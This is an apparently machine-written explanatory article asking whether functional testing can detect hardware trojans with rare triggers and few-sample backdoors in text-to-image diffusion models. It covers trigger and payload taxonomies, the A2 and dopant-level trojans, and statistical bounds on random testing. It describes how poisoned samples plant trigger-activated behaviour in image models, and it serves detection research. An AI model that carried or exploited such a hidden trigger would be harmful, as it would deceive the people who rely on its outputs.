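# Hardware trojans with rare triggers and few-sample backdoors in text-to-image models: can functional testing find them?

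## What are hardware trojans and diffusion-model backdoors, and what is a functional test?

A hardware trojan is a malicious modification of an integrated circuit (chip). In machine learning, a backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The two come from different industries and research fields, but both are hard for a buyer to detect because the altered product gives correct results on nearly every input that anyone would think to try.

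A chip with a hardware trojan can come back from the factory and pass all its tests. Among its millions of logic gates are a few that its designer never drew. They have no effect unless certain internal signals all take unusual values at once, and then the chip produces a wrong result or leaks a secret key. Similarly, an image model with a backdoor, downloaded from a public website, can draw a dog whenever the prompt asks for one, except when the prompt also contains a certain odd phrase, which makes it draw a cat. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image generators, gives this swap as an example of one class of planted behaviour. Other classes produce one fixed picture, stamp a patch on the picture or change its style.

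In both fields, the trigger is the condition that activates a trojan or backdoor, and the payload is the hidden behaviour that follows. A trojan or backdoor is dormant when its trigger is absent.

### From design to finished chip

Chip designers mostly work by describing a circuit in code, using a hardware description language. A synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, which lists the gates and the wires between them. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing that a factory uses to make the chip. Most teams buy some ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller, from other firms and integrate them with their own work.

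Most of them don't own a factory either. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that the cost of modern fabrication has split the industry into design houses, which produce layout files, and outside foundries, which turn the files into silicon. A dishonest foundry, a single engineer there, or someone who intercepts the file on its way could change the layout. Unlike a software flaw, the change can't be patched out of a finished chip.

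*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life, and concludes that trojans can enter at only three: design, integration and manufacturing. It scores the threat from groups of conspirators from 0 to 10. The score is 10 when a designer, an integrator and a manufacturer collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores are based on the team's judgment of a plausible ordering, not on measurement. Removing the designer lowers the score more because designers know which internal states are rare, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to spot. The team also considers the testing stage critical, since a compromised test house could pass chips that nobody had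 really checked.

Much of the detection literature nevertheless assumes that the foundry is dishonest and the designer is honest. Under that assumption, the tester has a trojan-free reference to compare the chip with.

### Gates, test vectors and scan chains

Every signal in a digital chip is either 0 or 1. A gate combines a few signals into a new one. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1. Most wires between gates carry internal signals that never reach a pin on the outside of the chip. Storage cells called flip-flops, grouped into registers, hold bits from one clock tick to the next, so a chip's output depends on its stored state as well as its current inputs.

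A test vector is one set of input bits applied to the circuit. Vectors applied only through the pins give poor control over the interior, so designers usually add scan chains. In test mode, a scan chain links the flip-flops into one long line. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into the line, runs the circuit for one clock cycle, and shifts the new contents out to read them. The tester can therefore set and read the internal state, but the logic still determines the signals between the flip-flops. The tester also has to decide which of an enormous number of patterns to load.

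Factory tests use input patterns that expose accidental damage. A standard target is the stuck-at fault, a wire that stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the circuit does. *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing* (Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what such tests can leave out. Two trees of OR gates feed the two inputs of one AND gate. To check the AND gate for every stuck-at fault, a tester needs only the input pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The pair (0, 0) detects no additional faults, so the test set may never include it. This pair is also rare, because an OR tree outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 0. If each tree had eight inputs, random vectors would produce (0, 0) about once in 65,536 tries. A trojan that responded only to that pair could pass the fault test.

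The difficulty is knowing which state to try. A tester who knew could reach it by setting all sixteen inputs to 0, and would find the trojan with a single vector.

A rare node is an internal signal that seldom takes one of its two values under random inputs. Much of the work on trojan detection involves searching for test vectors that push several rare nodes to their unusual values at once. Since nobody knows the real trigger, researchers score a test set on a large sample of possible triggers. The test set's trigger coverage is the share of that sample it activates.

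### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, takes a prompt and a block of random noise and returns a picture. Lin and colleagues write this as *w* = *M*(*y*, *ε*), where *M* is the model, *y* the prompt, *ε* the noise and *w* the picture. A number called the random seed fixes the noise. With the same software and settings, the same prompt and seed give the same picture, and changing only the seed gives a different picture of the same subject.

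A tokenizer first splits the prompt into words and word fragments, called tokens, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. A neural network called the text encoder then converts these numbers into vectors that reflect each token's meaning in context. (These vectors are lists of numbers, unrelated to a chip's test vectors.) The main network was trained on captioned pictures with noise mixed in, and learned to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts part of the estimated noise at each step, leaving a clean picture after perhaps a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

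The words steer the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention. At each step the network computes, for every region *i* of the image and every token *j*, a weight

*a<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>m</sub>* / √*d*),

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is a vector computed from the region, *k<sub>j</sub>* a vector computed from the token, and *d* the length of these vectors. The weights for one region add up to 1, and the region receives information from the tokens in those proportions. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", the regions where the animal is forming will tend to give "dog" a large weight. Someone with access to the model's internals can therefore draw a map for each word of where in the picture it had its effect.

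Training a large image model from scratch takes a lot of computing time and a huge set of captioned pictures, which is the main reason people use weights made by strangers. They download a base model and adapt it, or download a version already adapted to a style, a character or a product. Adapting a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of pictures is called fine-tuning. A popular shortcut is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base model unchanged and stores the changes in a small add-on file. Where the base model has a table of weights *W*, the add-on supplies two thin tables *B* and *A*, and the software uses *W* + *BA* instead. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an add-on of rank 8 holds 16,000 numbers instead of a million. These files are quick to make and easy to share, but a reader can't easily tell what they do by looking at the numbers in them.

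An attacker usually plants a backdoor with poisoned samples, training examples altered so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the payload. In some published attacks a handful is enough. Lin and colleagues' notation makes it possible to say exactly what the attacker wants from the backdoored model *M̂*. Let *t*(*y*) be the prompt *y* with the trigger in it, and *y*\* the prompt whose picture the attacker would like to appear instead. Then

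*M̂*(*y*, *ε*) ≈ *M*(*y*, *ε*) for clean prompts, and *M̂*(*t*(*y*), *ε*) ≈ *M*(*y*\*, *ε*) for triggered ones.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. It measures how well the backdoor works for someone who knows the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only how the model responds to clean prompts, and on those a backdoored model looks the same as one without a backdoor.

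### Testing by inputs and outputs

Functional testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking its outputs against what they should be. When the system is a chip, or a simulation of its design, this is called logic testing. In the procedure that Dupuis and colleagues describe, the tester applies input vectors to the manufactured chip and checks whether each output bit matches the value that the designer computed beforehand by simulation.

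Any such comparison needs a golden reference, which is a chip, design or model known to be clean. In logic testing, the designer's netlist serves as the reference, so the tester does not need a clean chip. This works against a dishonest foundry. It gives much less protection if the trojan came from a third-party block, because the simulation of the netlist then contains the trojan too. Even if a test vector hit the trigger, the chip and the simulation would both produce the payload, and their outputs would match. To detect the trojan, the tester would need an independent specification of what the block should do.

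Functional testing is less exact for an image model because no single picture is the correct output for a prompt. The tester supplies prompts and seeds, and a person or another model judges whether each picture matches its prompt. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, for much of their scoring. Untampered image models also make mistakes, such as leaving out an object or giving a hand six fingers, so one bad picture is weak evidence of tampering. A payload that only shifts the style could pass for ordinary variation.

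Tests also differ in how much the tester can see. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the inputs and outputs, as with a model behind a web service or a chip reached through its pins. Grey-box testing adds some intermediate values, and white-box testing gives access to all the internals, including a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model file has white-box access, whether or not they use it.

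Chips can also be tested with side-channel measurements, which record physical quantities such as power consumption, signal delay or electromagnetic emission instead of logical outputs. An extra circuit may disturb these quantities even while it is dormant. Process variation, the normal physical difference between chips of the same design, also disturbs them, and Dupuis and colleagues warn that this can hide a small trojan. They add that side-channel methods mostly depend on real chips known to be clean, which are very hard to obtain.

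### Where the comparison came from

The comparison between altered chips and altered models goes back at least to 2017, when three engineers at the University of Maryland carried the hardware vocabulary over to neural networks. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, imagined a company that buys a face-recognition network for its door locks from a vendor who has secretly trained it to admit a spy as well. The buyer tests the network on the faces of people who are allowed in. The spy's face is not among them, so the test finds nothing. Liu and colleagues drew the parallel on two points: the altered product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, and it departs sharply from correct behaviour under a rare condition. (Srivastava later co-wrote the NIST white paper on chip supply chains.)

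They also explained where the parallel fails. Neural networks are approximate and their users tolerate occasional errors, so a wrong answer does not suggest an attack the way a wrong bit from a chip does. The buyer, who could not have built the network, also has no golden reference to compare it with. Both points are stronger for image generators, which do not even have a list of correct answers. A fine-tuned model can be compared with its base model, but the two are meant to differ.

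The two fields also overlap because neural networks run on chips, which can contain trojans. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied trojans in the circuitry of a network that reads handwritten digits. Altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to make the network read a chosen trigger image as a chosen digit, and tests on ordinary data did not reveal the change. Someone who inspected only the network's weights would miss the trojan, because it is in the circuitry.

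### Before use and during use

Finding a dormant trojan or backdoor before anyone relies on the product is a different task from detecting its trigger during use. Published results often cover only one of these tasks, and readers can easily mistake a good score on one for a good score on the other. A tester working before use has to search for a trigger that may not exist. A monitor running during use receives the trigger among its other inputs and only has to flag it as unusual, but it must check every input, in time to act, and without too many false alarms.

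For chips, Dupuis and colleagues distinguish testing after fabrication from run-time monitoring, which uses devices such as thermal sensors, security monitors or redundant circuits. They regard run-time monitoring as the last line of defence for critical applications. For models, the corresponding terms are model-level detection, which decides whether a model has a backdoor without being given a triggered prompt, and input-level detection, which decides whether a given prompt contains a trigger. Usage varies; Lin and colleagues, for example, apply "model-level" to methods that remove a backdoor.

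A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Liu and colleagues built an input-level detector for their own neural trojans that caught 99.8% of trigger images but also flagged 12.2% of legitimate ones. If ten trigger images arrived among 10,000 legitimate ones, the detector would probably catch all ten and raise about 1,220 false alarms. The buyer also could not have used it to learn whether the network had a trojan before the first trigger arrived.

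Some defences don't require the buyer to know whether a network is clean. Liu and colleagues also retrained the suspect network on legitimate data, which cut the rate at which triggers worked from over 99% to under 6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 98% to 96%.

### Reported cases in commercial chips

Publicly confirmed cases of malicious trojans in commercial chips are very hard to find. *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, an undated trade guide from Tech Design Forum, reports no known disclosed example of one deployed without the chip designer's knowledge. John Hallman, who managed trust and security products at the design-software firm Siemens EDA, said that in open forums "there really are no documented cases" of malicious implants. He was quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, written soon after the US CHIPS Act of 2022. He also called the hardware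 community far more tight-lipped than the software community, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence about how often malicious implants occur.

The best-documented dispute concerns the ProASIC3, a customer-configurable chip with military uses made by the US firm Microsemi. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported that a secret key opened hidden functions in it. Their paper, *Silicon scanning reveals hidden*, called this the first documented discovery of a backdoor in a real-world chip, where "backdoor" means a concealed way in. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* says that an early draft leaked that May and set off rumours about Chinese manufacturers. Microsemi said the chip had an internal test facility. According to SecurityWeek, the company said it checked that the feature was disabled on shipped devices, and commentators wondered what kind of device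 the researchers had examined. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) includes part of the researchers' answer, which was that they had extracted the key in a day and that it was the same across four of the company's chip families. Both sides agree that some privileged access existed, but malicious intent remains unproven, and a feature included by the designer is different from a trojan added by an outsider. The researchers extracted the key by analysing the chip's physical signals, not by checking its outputs.

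Other reported cases have less evidence behind them. Syrian radars failed to detect attacking jets in 2007, which raised suspicions that someone had altered the equipment, but the technical details have never become public. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) calls this the case that has received the most attention. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had implanted components in server motherboards. The companies named in the story denied it, British and American agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and no technical proof has appeared. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) cites a similar allegation under the name "Long Hack". Even if true, the motherboard allegations would concern circuit boards more than the inside of a chip.

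Counterfeits, by contrast, are well documented. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade chips, using part numbers that did not exist. According to Communications of the ACM, it received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and bought bogus parts from a handful of them. A fake part is not a trojan, but the purchases show how easily an unverified chip can reach a buyer. Because no trojan has been confirmed in the field, researchers test their detection methods on trojans they build themselves.

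## What triggers and payloads can a hardware trojan have?

Trojans built by researchers vary so much that a functional test that exposes one kind can be useless against another. Some are triggered by a single combination of signals, some by a long series of events or by heat, and some have no trigger. Their payloads range from a wrong output bit to a faint fluctuation in power that leaks a secret key.

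### The standard taxonomy

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), credit Wang, Tehranipoor and Plusquellic with the first detailed taxonomy, from 2008. It classified trojans by their physical form, what activates them and what they do. According to Dupuis and colleagues, it covered trojans inserted by a dishonest foundry, and newer taxonomies added two attributes once researchers also began to distrust the design stage: the phase at which the attacker inserts the trojan and the level of abstraction. The level of abstraction is the description of the chip that the attacker changes, from a plan of its modules down to the finished geometry.

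A widely used classification of hardware trojans comes from Trust-Hub, a website where hardware-security researchers share test material. The table below follows the classes in Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* and gives one example of each.

| Attribute | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of insertion | Specification | Someone alters the stated temperature limits, so the chip fails in normal use |
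| | Design | A block from another firm contains extra logic |
| | Fabrication | The foundry changes the masks that print the circuit |
| | Testing | A test house leaves out the vectors that would expose a trojan |
| | Assembly and package | An unshielded wire between two chips gives off a readable signal |
| Level of abstraction | System | One module passes altered data to the next |
| | Development environment | A design tool adds logic while translating the code |
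| | Register-transfer (the hardware code) | A line of code copies a key to the wrong register |
| | Gate | The netlist contains a few extra gates |
| | Layout | A transistor is narrower than the designer intended and switches late |
| | Physical | Extra cells occupy an empty area of the chip |
| Activation | Always on | A thin wire wears out early |
| | Internal, by time | A counter reaches a set value after months of use |
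| | Internal, by physical condition | The chip reaches a certain temperature |
| | External, by user input | Someone types a certain phrase |
| | External, by another component | Another chip on the board sends a certain message |
| Effect | Changed function | An error checker accepts a corrupt message |
| | Degraded performance | The chip slows down or drains its battery |
| | Leaked information | A secret key leaves through an unused port |
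| | Denial of service | The processor stops responding |
| Location | Processor | Instructions run in the wrong order |
| | Memory | A stored value changes |
| | Input and output | Data changes on its way out of a serial port |
| | Power supply | The voltage drops in one part of the chip |
| | Clock grid | Some modules stop receiving clock ticks |

Trust-Hub lists physical characteristics as a sixth attribute, including the trojan's size, how widely its parts are spread, and whether it is functional or parametric. A functional trojan adds or removes transistors or gates, while a parametric trojan modifies existing ones, for example by changing a wire's thickness.

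### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

For years each research group tested its detector on its own trojans, with its own assumptions and measure of success, so nobody could compare the results. To solve this problem, Shakya, He and colleagues built a shared collection of benchmarks for Trust-Hub, which they describe in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (2017). Each benchmark is an ordinary circuit with a trojan added. The documentation gives the trojan's location and effect, and most benchmarks come with a test file that activates it. Some also include a clean version of the circuit as a golden reference. The team asks researchers to look up the trojan's location only after running their detector, since knowing it beforehand could bias the result.

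The website held 91 benchmarks in 2017, and the team's published breakdown covers 88. Of these, 80 trojans are inserted during design and only 8 during fabrication, although much of the detection literature assumes a dishonest foundry. There are 79 triggered trojans and 11 that are always on. Some benchmarks have more than one effect: 35 change the circuit's function, 34 deny service, 24 leak information and 3 degrade performance. No trojan is inserted at specification, testing or assembly, and none is in memory, so a good score on the collection is no evidence that a method can detect those classes.

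The collection still became a common resource. A Trust-Hub project poster (2023) reports 36 downloads a day between July 2020 and March 2023, with trojan benchmarks among the top categories.

### What a test must do to activate each kind of trigger

To expose a trojan, a logic test has to activate the trigger and carry the payload's effect to an output that the tester checks. Krieg (2023) notes in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* that triggers usually depend on rare values or rare sequences. These correspond to combinational and sequential triggers, which require very different tests.

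A combinational trigger depends on the values that several signals have at the same moment. The tester needs one vector that gives all of them the required values at once. What happened earlier doesn't matter, and scan chains make the required state easier to reach. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. Dupuis and colleagues give the example of 100 candidate signals, from which a trigger might use any two, three or four. The number of groups is

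4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 = 4,087,875.

One vector can cover many groups, so a tester needs far fewer than four million vectors. But the number of possible groups grows steeply with group size, and two early methods in their survey dealt only with triggers of two or three signals.

A sequential trigger depends on history, such as a count of events or a series of states in the right order. The tester has to apply the whole series or run the chip long enough to complete the count. A 40-bit counter advancing a billion times a second would take about 18 minutes to run through, and each further bit would double the time. Scan chains help less with these triggers because they normally run the circuit for only a cycle or so between loads, and they don't include storage cells that a foundry has secretly added. Dupuis and colleagues consider logic testing hardly effective against sequential triggers.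 For two Trust-Hub benchmarks built on the same serial-port circuit and with the same payload, Shakya and colleagues put the chance of activation at about 1 in 6 million for the combinational trigger and 1 in 12 billion for the sequential one.

Other triggers depend on a physical condition. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar list temperature, voltage, electromagnetic interference, humidity and altitude, and also mention activation from outside through an antenna. To activate such a trojan, the tester has to reproduce the condition, perhaps together with particular inputs. A test set that covers every logical state at room temperature could still miss a trojan that responds only to heat. Some triggers are analog, meaning they respond to a continuous quantity, such as stored electric charge, instead of to zeros and ones. Ordinary logic simulation does not represent such quantities.

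An always-on trojan has no trigger, so the tester only has to notice its effect. If it changed ordinary outputs, the first few test vectors would probably expose it. An always-on trojan therefore passes a functional test only if its effect is outside what the test compares, as with a weakened wire on a path the chip seldom uses.

### What a test can see of each payload

Logic testing is best suited to payloads that change the circuit's outputs, but it can miss even these. A wrong value inside the circuit may disappear before it reaches an output. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the gate outputs 0 even when the other input is wrong. Test generators therefore look for vectors that both activate a possible trigger and let the resulting error reach an output.

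The error may also be in something the test doesn't check. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe the Illinois Malicious Processor, a research design by King and colleagues that let an intruder log in without a password and with full control of the system. The modifications added less than 1% to the processor's logic. A tester who checked only the processor's arithmetic would have had no reason to find them.

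Denial of service is easy to see once it happens, because the chip stops or an expected output never comes, but its cause might still go unexplained. If one chip in a batch froze during testing, the factory could reasonably discard it as defective and never look for a trojan.

A payload that degrades reliability leaves the chip working correctly when new. One Trust-Hub benchmark widens a wire in a network controller so that neighbouring signals interfere with each other, and another narrows some of its power lines. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, cite earlier work by Shiyanovskii and colleagues on a change to the manufacturing process that makes a chip age faster. The date of failure is hard to predict, which makes this kind of payload less useful to an attacker. To detect it, a tester would have to run the chip at full speed under stress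 or age it artificially, which tests with standard vectors at lower speeds don't do.

A trojan can leak information by a logical route or a physical one. In one benchmark, the trojan sends an internal value out through a test pin. A tester who activated it could see a mismatch between that pin and the simulation. A trojan that leaks information through power consumption or radio emission causes no such mismatch.

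### Why a physical leak passes a logic test

Suppose a chip turns an input *x* and a secret key *k* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*, *k*), and draws power *p*(*x*, *k*) while doing so. A trojan that leaks the key through power changes only the second quantity:

*y*′ = *f*(*x*, *k*), but *p*′ = *p*(*x*, *k*) + *h*(*x*, *k*),

where *h* is a small extra amount from which someone with a suitable instrument can work out the key. The logic tester compares *y*′ with *f*(*x*, *k*), and the two are equal for every *x*. Trying every possible input would not help, and neither would activating the trigger, because the payload never alters a bit that the tester reads. The same applies to radio emission, since changing currents in a chip's wires give off weak electromagnetic waves whether or not the bits are correct. Dupuis and colleagues accordingly restrict logic testing to trojans that change a circuit's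 function.

The first trojan designed for insertion at the foundry added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit, according to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016). The gates raised and lowered the chip's current in a pattern that slowly leaked the key. The trojan was always on, and the attacker needed physical access to the device to measure the current.

Becker and colleagues showed that a trojan can leak a secret key without adding any gates. They altered existing transistors in a circuit for one step of AES, a standard encryption method. The circuit's style was meant to keep power consumption from depending on the data, but after the change, one part drew roughly twice its normal power for a particular combination of data, while its logical output stayed correct. They then simulated an attack that predicts the power consumption for each possible key and checks which prediction fits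 best. For the correct key, the correlation between predicted and simulated power reached 0.997. The same attack did not reveal the key in the unaltered circuit. Several common power attacks, run without knowledge of the trojan, worked no better on the altered circuit than on the clean one, so a standard security evaluation might have missed the change.

These figures come from a simulation without electrical noise, and they cover one step of the encryption instead of a working chip. A real attacker would get a weaker signal, but the trojan would be no easier to find with a logic test because the chip's outputs would still be correct.

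### The random-number generator that passed its tests

Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing the type of dopant in selected transistors can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 without adding any wires or transistors. Becker and colleagues first presented this technique in 2013. Its best-known target was a random-number generator design derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

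The generator is meant to produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. It collects unpredictable physical noise and processes it with AES. In the altered version, most of the internal state was constant, which left only *n* unpredictable bits, with *n* chosen by the attacker. With *n* = 32, someone who knew the constants would need to try at most 2<sup>32</sup> numbers instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. That is about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to try.

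The altered generator passed the design's built-in self-test, which runs whenever the chip is switched on. This test feeds a known stream of bits through the generator, compares a 32-bit checksum of four outputs with a stored value, and then checks the noise source. With *n* = 32, the generator also passed every test in NIST's statistical test suite for random numbers.

The statistical result is less surprising, because AES output looks random even when the inputs differ in only a few bits, and the suite tests for patterns in the output, not for how much of the internal state is unpredictable. The self-test is a functional test with known inputs and an expected result, but it missed the trojan because it compared only a short checksum of the four numbers. The numbers were wrong, but their checksum was right. An accidental fault would produce such a match about once in 4.3 billion cases, which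 is ample protection against defects, but those odds do not apply to a deliberate change. Since the trojan was always on, comparing the four numbers in full would have exposed it.

Testers could not easily make that comparison, because Intel had left scan chains out of the generator. Scan chains let a tester read internal values, and Intel omitted them because that access could also help an attacker. Becker and colleagues concluded that a trojan able to pass the self-test would pass functional testing as a whole. Their result is strong evidence against relying on a compressed self-test, but weaker evidence against functional testing in general. Yang and colleagues note that a dopant-level trojan can use only the circuits already present, so it is hard to give it an elaborate trigger, which makes it easier for functional tests to find.

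Becker and colleagues also expected the change to escape inspection under a microscope. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) disputed this in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, after using electron-beam and ion-beam imaging to make the dopant types visible on a test chip.

### A2 and the analog trigger

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a trojan with the opposite strengths. It has a very selective trigger, and they tested it in manufactured chips. They added it to the OR1200, an open-source processor, where it took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The trigger stores a little electric charge each time a certain wire switches between 0 and 1, and the charge leaks away when the switching stops. Only rapid, repeated switching builds up enough charge to activate the payload. The payload changes the bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary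 program or the operating system, which gives an ordinary program full control of the machine.

The team tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Programs written to activate the trojan did so on every chip at every temperature. Five programs from a standard benchmark suite never activated it across the same temperature range.

Part of the reason is that the trigger resets itself. A digital counter can keep its count between tests while the power stays on, so a long series of tests might eventually complete the count. In A2 the charge drains away, so separate bursts of activity do not add up. An activated trigger switched off again after about 1 or 5 microseconds, depending on the type of transistor. The team had a real chip made because digital simulation tools leave out the charge, and simulating a whole processor in enough electrical detail was impractical.

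Even a test that happened to activate A2 might not reveal it. Most software runs the same way with or without extra processor privileges, so the program would finish and give the right answer. To notice the trojan, the tester would also have to check the privilege bit and know what it should be at that moment.

The team tested only five programs, chosen to represent ordinary work rather than to search for trojans. The experiment shows that normal software is unlikely to activate the trigger, but not how a test set designed to produce rapid switching throughout the chip would perform. Yang and colleagues argued that anything short of comprehensive testing would probably fail. They also expected little from power measurements, because the trigger used no more than 0.5 microwatts in their simulations, while the processor drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts. They recommended checking the processor's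 behaviour while it is in use. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, later worked on detecting analog trojans from within the chip.

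## What does a passed test prove about a trigger nobody knows?

If every random test passes, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often a trigger can occur among inputs of the kind tested.

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random and each one has probability *p* of activating the trigger. One test then misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, *N* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The probability that at least one of them activates the trigger is therefore

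1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each random test has probability *p* of setting off the trigger, the chance that *N* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For a 95% chance of setting it off at least once, that has to fall to 0.05, which gives *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* tests. A trigger that responds to one random input in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests. Stopping after 1,000 would leave a 37% chance of missing it.

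### What clean tests rule out

The same calculation also gives an upper limit on *p* when *N* tests have all missed. If *p* were above about 3/*N*, that result would be less than 5% likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*.

Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of treatments, warns that detecting no adverse events does not show a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Both cautions also apply to tests of chips and image models.

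Suppose a company runs 10,000 prompts copied from its users and sees nothing wrong. If its checks would have caught the payload, it can conclude that fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind contain the trigger. A service that handles a million such prompts a day could still produce up to 300 triggered pictures daily. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the trigger and types it on purpose.

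Tests can easily fail to be independent. Ten thousand prompts built from fifty templates may share most of their words, so they explore much less than ten thousand independent prompts would. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the assumption of independence for the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that it can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

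Sequential triggers violate the assumption in another way, because they depend on earlier inputs or elapsed time, as Jain, Zhou and Guin note in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*. A trojan triggered by the ten-millionth operation is certain to pass a million tests, and may corrupt every output after that. The 3/*N* bound does not apply to it.

Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, recovered a similar bound by adding redundancy. Their design puts 12 copies of an untrusted circuit inside a simple trusted one, which sends each input to some of the copies and compares their answers. If the designer first tests the copies on up to *T* inputs, the design will almost certainly catch any trojan that later corrupts more than a fraction of the outputs on the order of 1/*T*. The proof requires independent inputs and an intended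 circuit whose answers do not depend on earlier inputs. The paper also proves that no scheme of this simple type can do much better. The activation formula shows why, since *T* random tests miss a trigger with *p* = 1/*T* about 37% of the time.

### A chip example

Suppose a trigger needs four internal signals to take their rare values at the same moment. If each does so a tenth of the time and the signals are independent, *p* = 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.0001, and about 30,000 random vectors give a 95% chance of activation. Each additional signal this rare multiplies the number of vectors needed by ten. The table assumes a tester who applies 100 million vectors a second.

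| Signals in the trigger | Probability per vector | Vectors for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 30,000 | 0.0003 seconds |
| 8 | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 million | 3 seconds |
| 12 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 3 trillion | 8 hours |
| 16 | 10<sup>−16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 9.5 years |

This speed is optimistic because shifting each pattern through a scan chain of 1,000 cells takes about 1,000 clock cycles. At that rate, testing would take about 9,500 years instead of nine and a half.

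The tester also doesn't know which signals form the trigger. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, estimate that a circuit of only 451 gates has about 10<sup>11</sup> possible four-signal triggers. That is too many to test separately, but each random vector tests many combinations at once. If there are *K* candidates and a random vector activates each with probability at least *p*, the chance that *N* vectors miss at least one is at most *K*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. About ln(20*K*)/*p* vectors are therefore enough to activate them all with 95% probability. For *K* = 10<sup>11</sup> that is 28/*p*, compared with 3/*p* for a single candidate, or 280,000 vectors when *p* is 0.0001. A trigger's rarity limits random testing much more than the number of candidates does.

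Real signals are seldom independent, because many of them depend on the same inputs. In Lyu and Mishra's paper, a small example circuit has five inputs and a trigger that uses three internal signals, each of which takes its rare value in 1/4 of random vectors. If the signals were independent, all three would take their rare values together in 1/64 of vectors. But they share inputs, and all three take their rare values whenever four of the inputs are set correctly, which happens in 1/16 of vectors, four times as often.

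It can also make a combination impossible. If a different signal from the same circuit replaces one of the three, any two can take their rare values together, but all three cannot. Tests cannot produce that combination and don't need to, because a trojan triggered by it would never activate.

The general rule replaces each probability after the first with a conditional one:

*p* = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) × …

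In the four-signal example, suppose that once one signal is at its rare value, each further signal also takes its rare value half the time. Then *p* = 0.1 × 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.0125, and 240 vectors are enough. If each does so only one time in a hundred, *p* drops to one in ten million and the tester needs 30 million vectors. Purpose-built test generators beat random vectors by working out these relationships from the netlist in advance.

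### A prompt example

A tester looking for a trigger word has a finite list to work through. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links text with pictures. CLIP's tokenizer has 49,408 tokens. If each image takes two seconds, generating one per token takes about 27 hours, which is feasible for anyone with a suitable graphics card.

A two-token trigger could be any of 49,408<sup>2</sup> ordered pairs, or about 2.4 billion, and generating one image for each would take about 155 years on one graphics card. A thousand cards could finish in about eight weeks, but they would need about 7,600 years to do the same for every three-token sequence.

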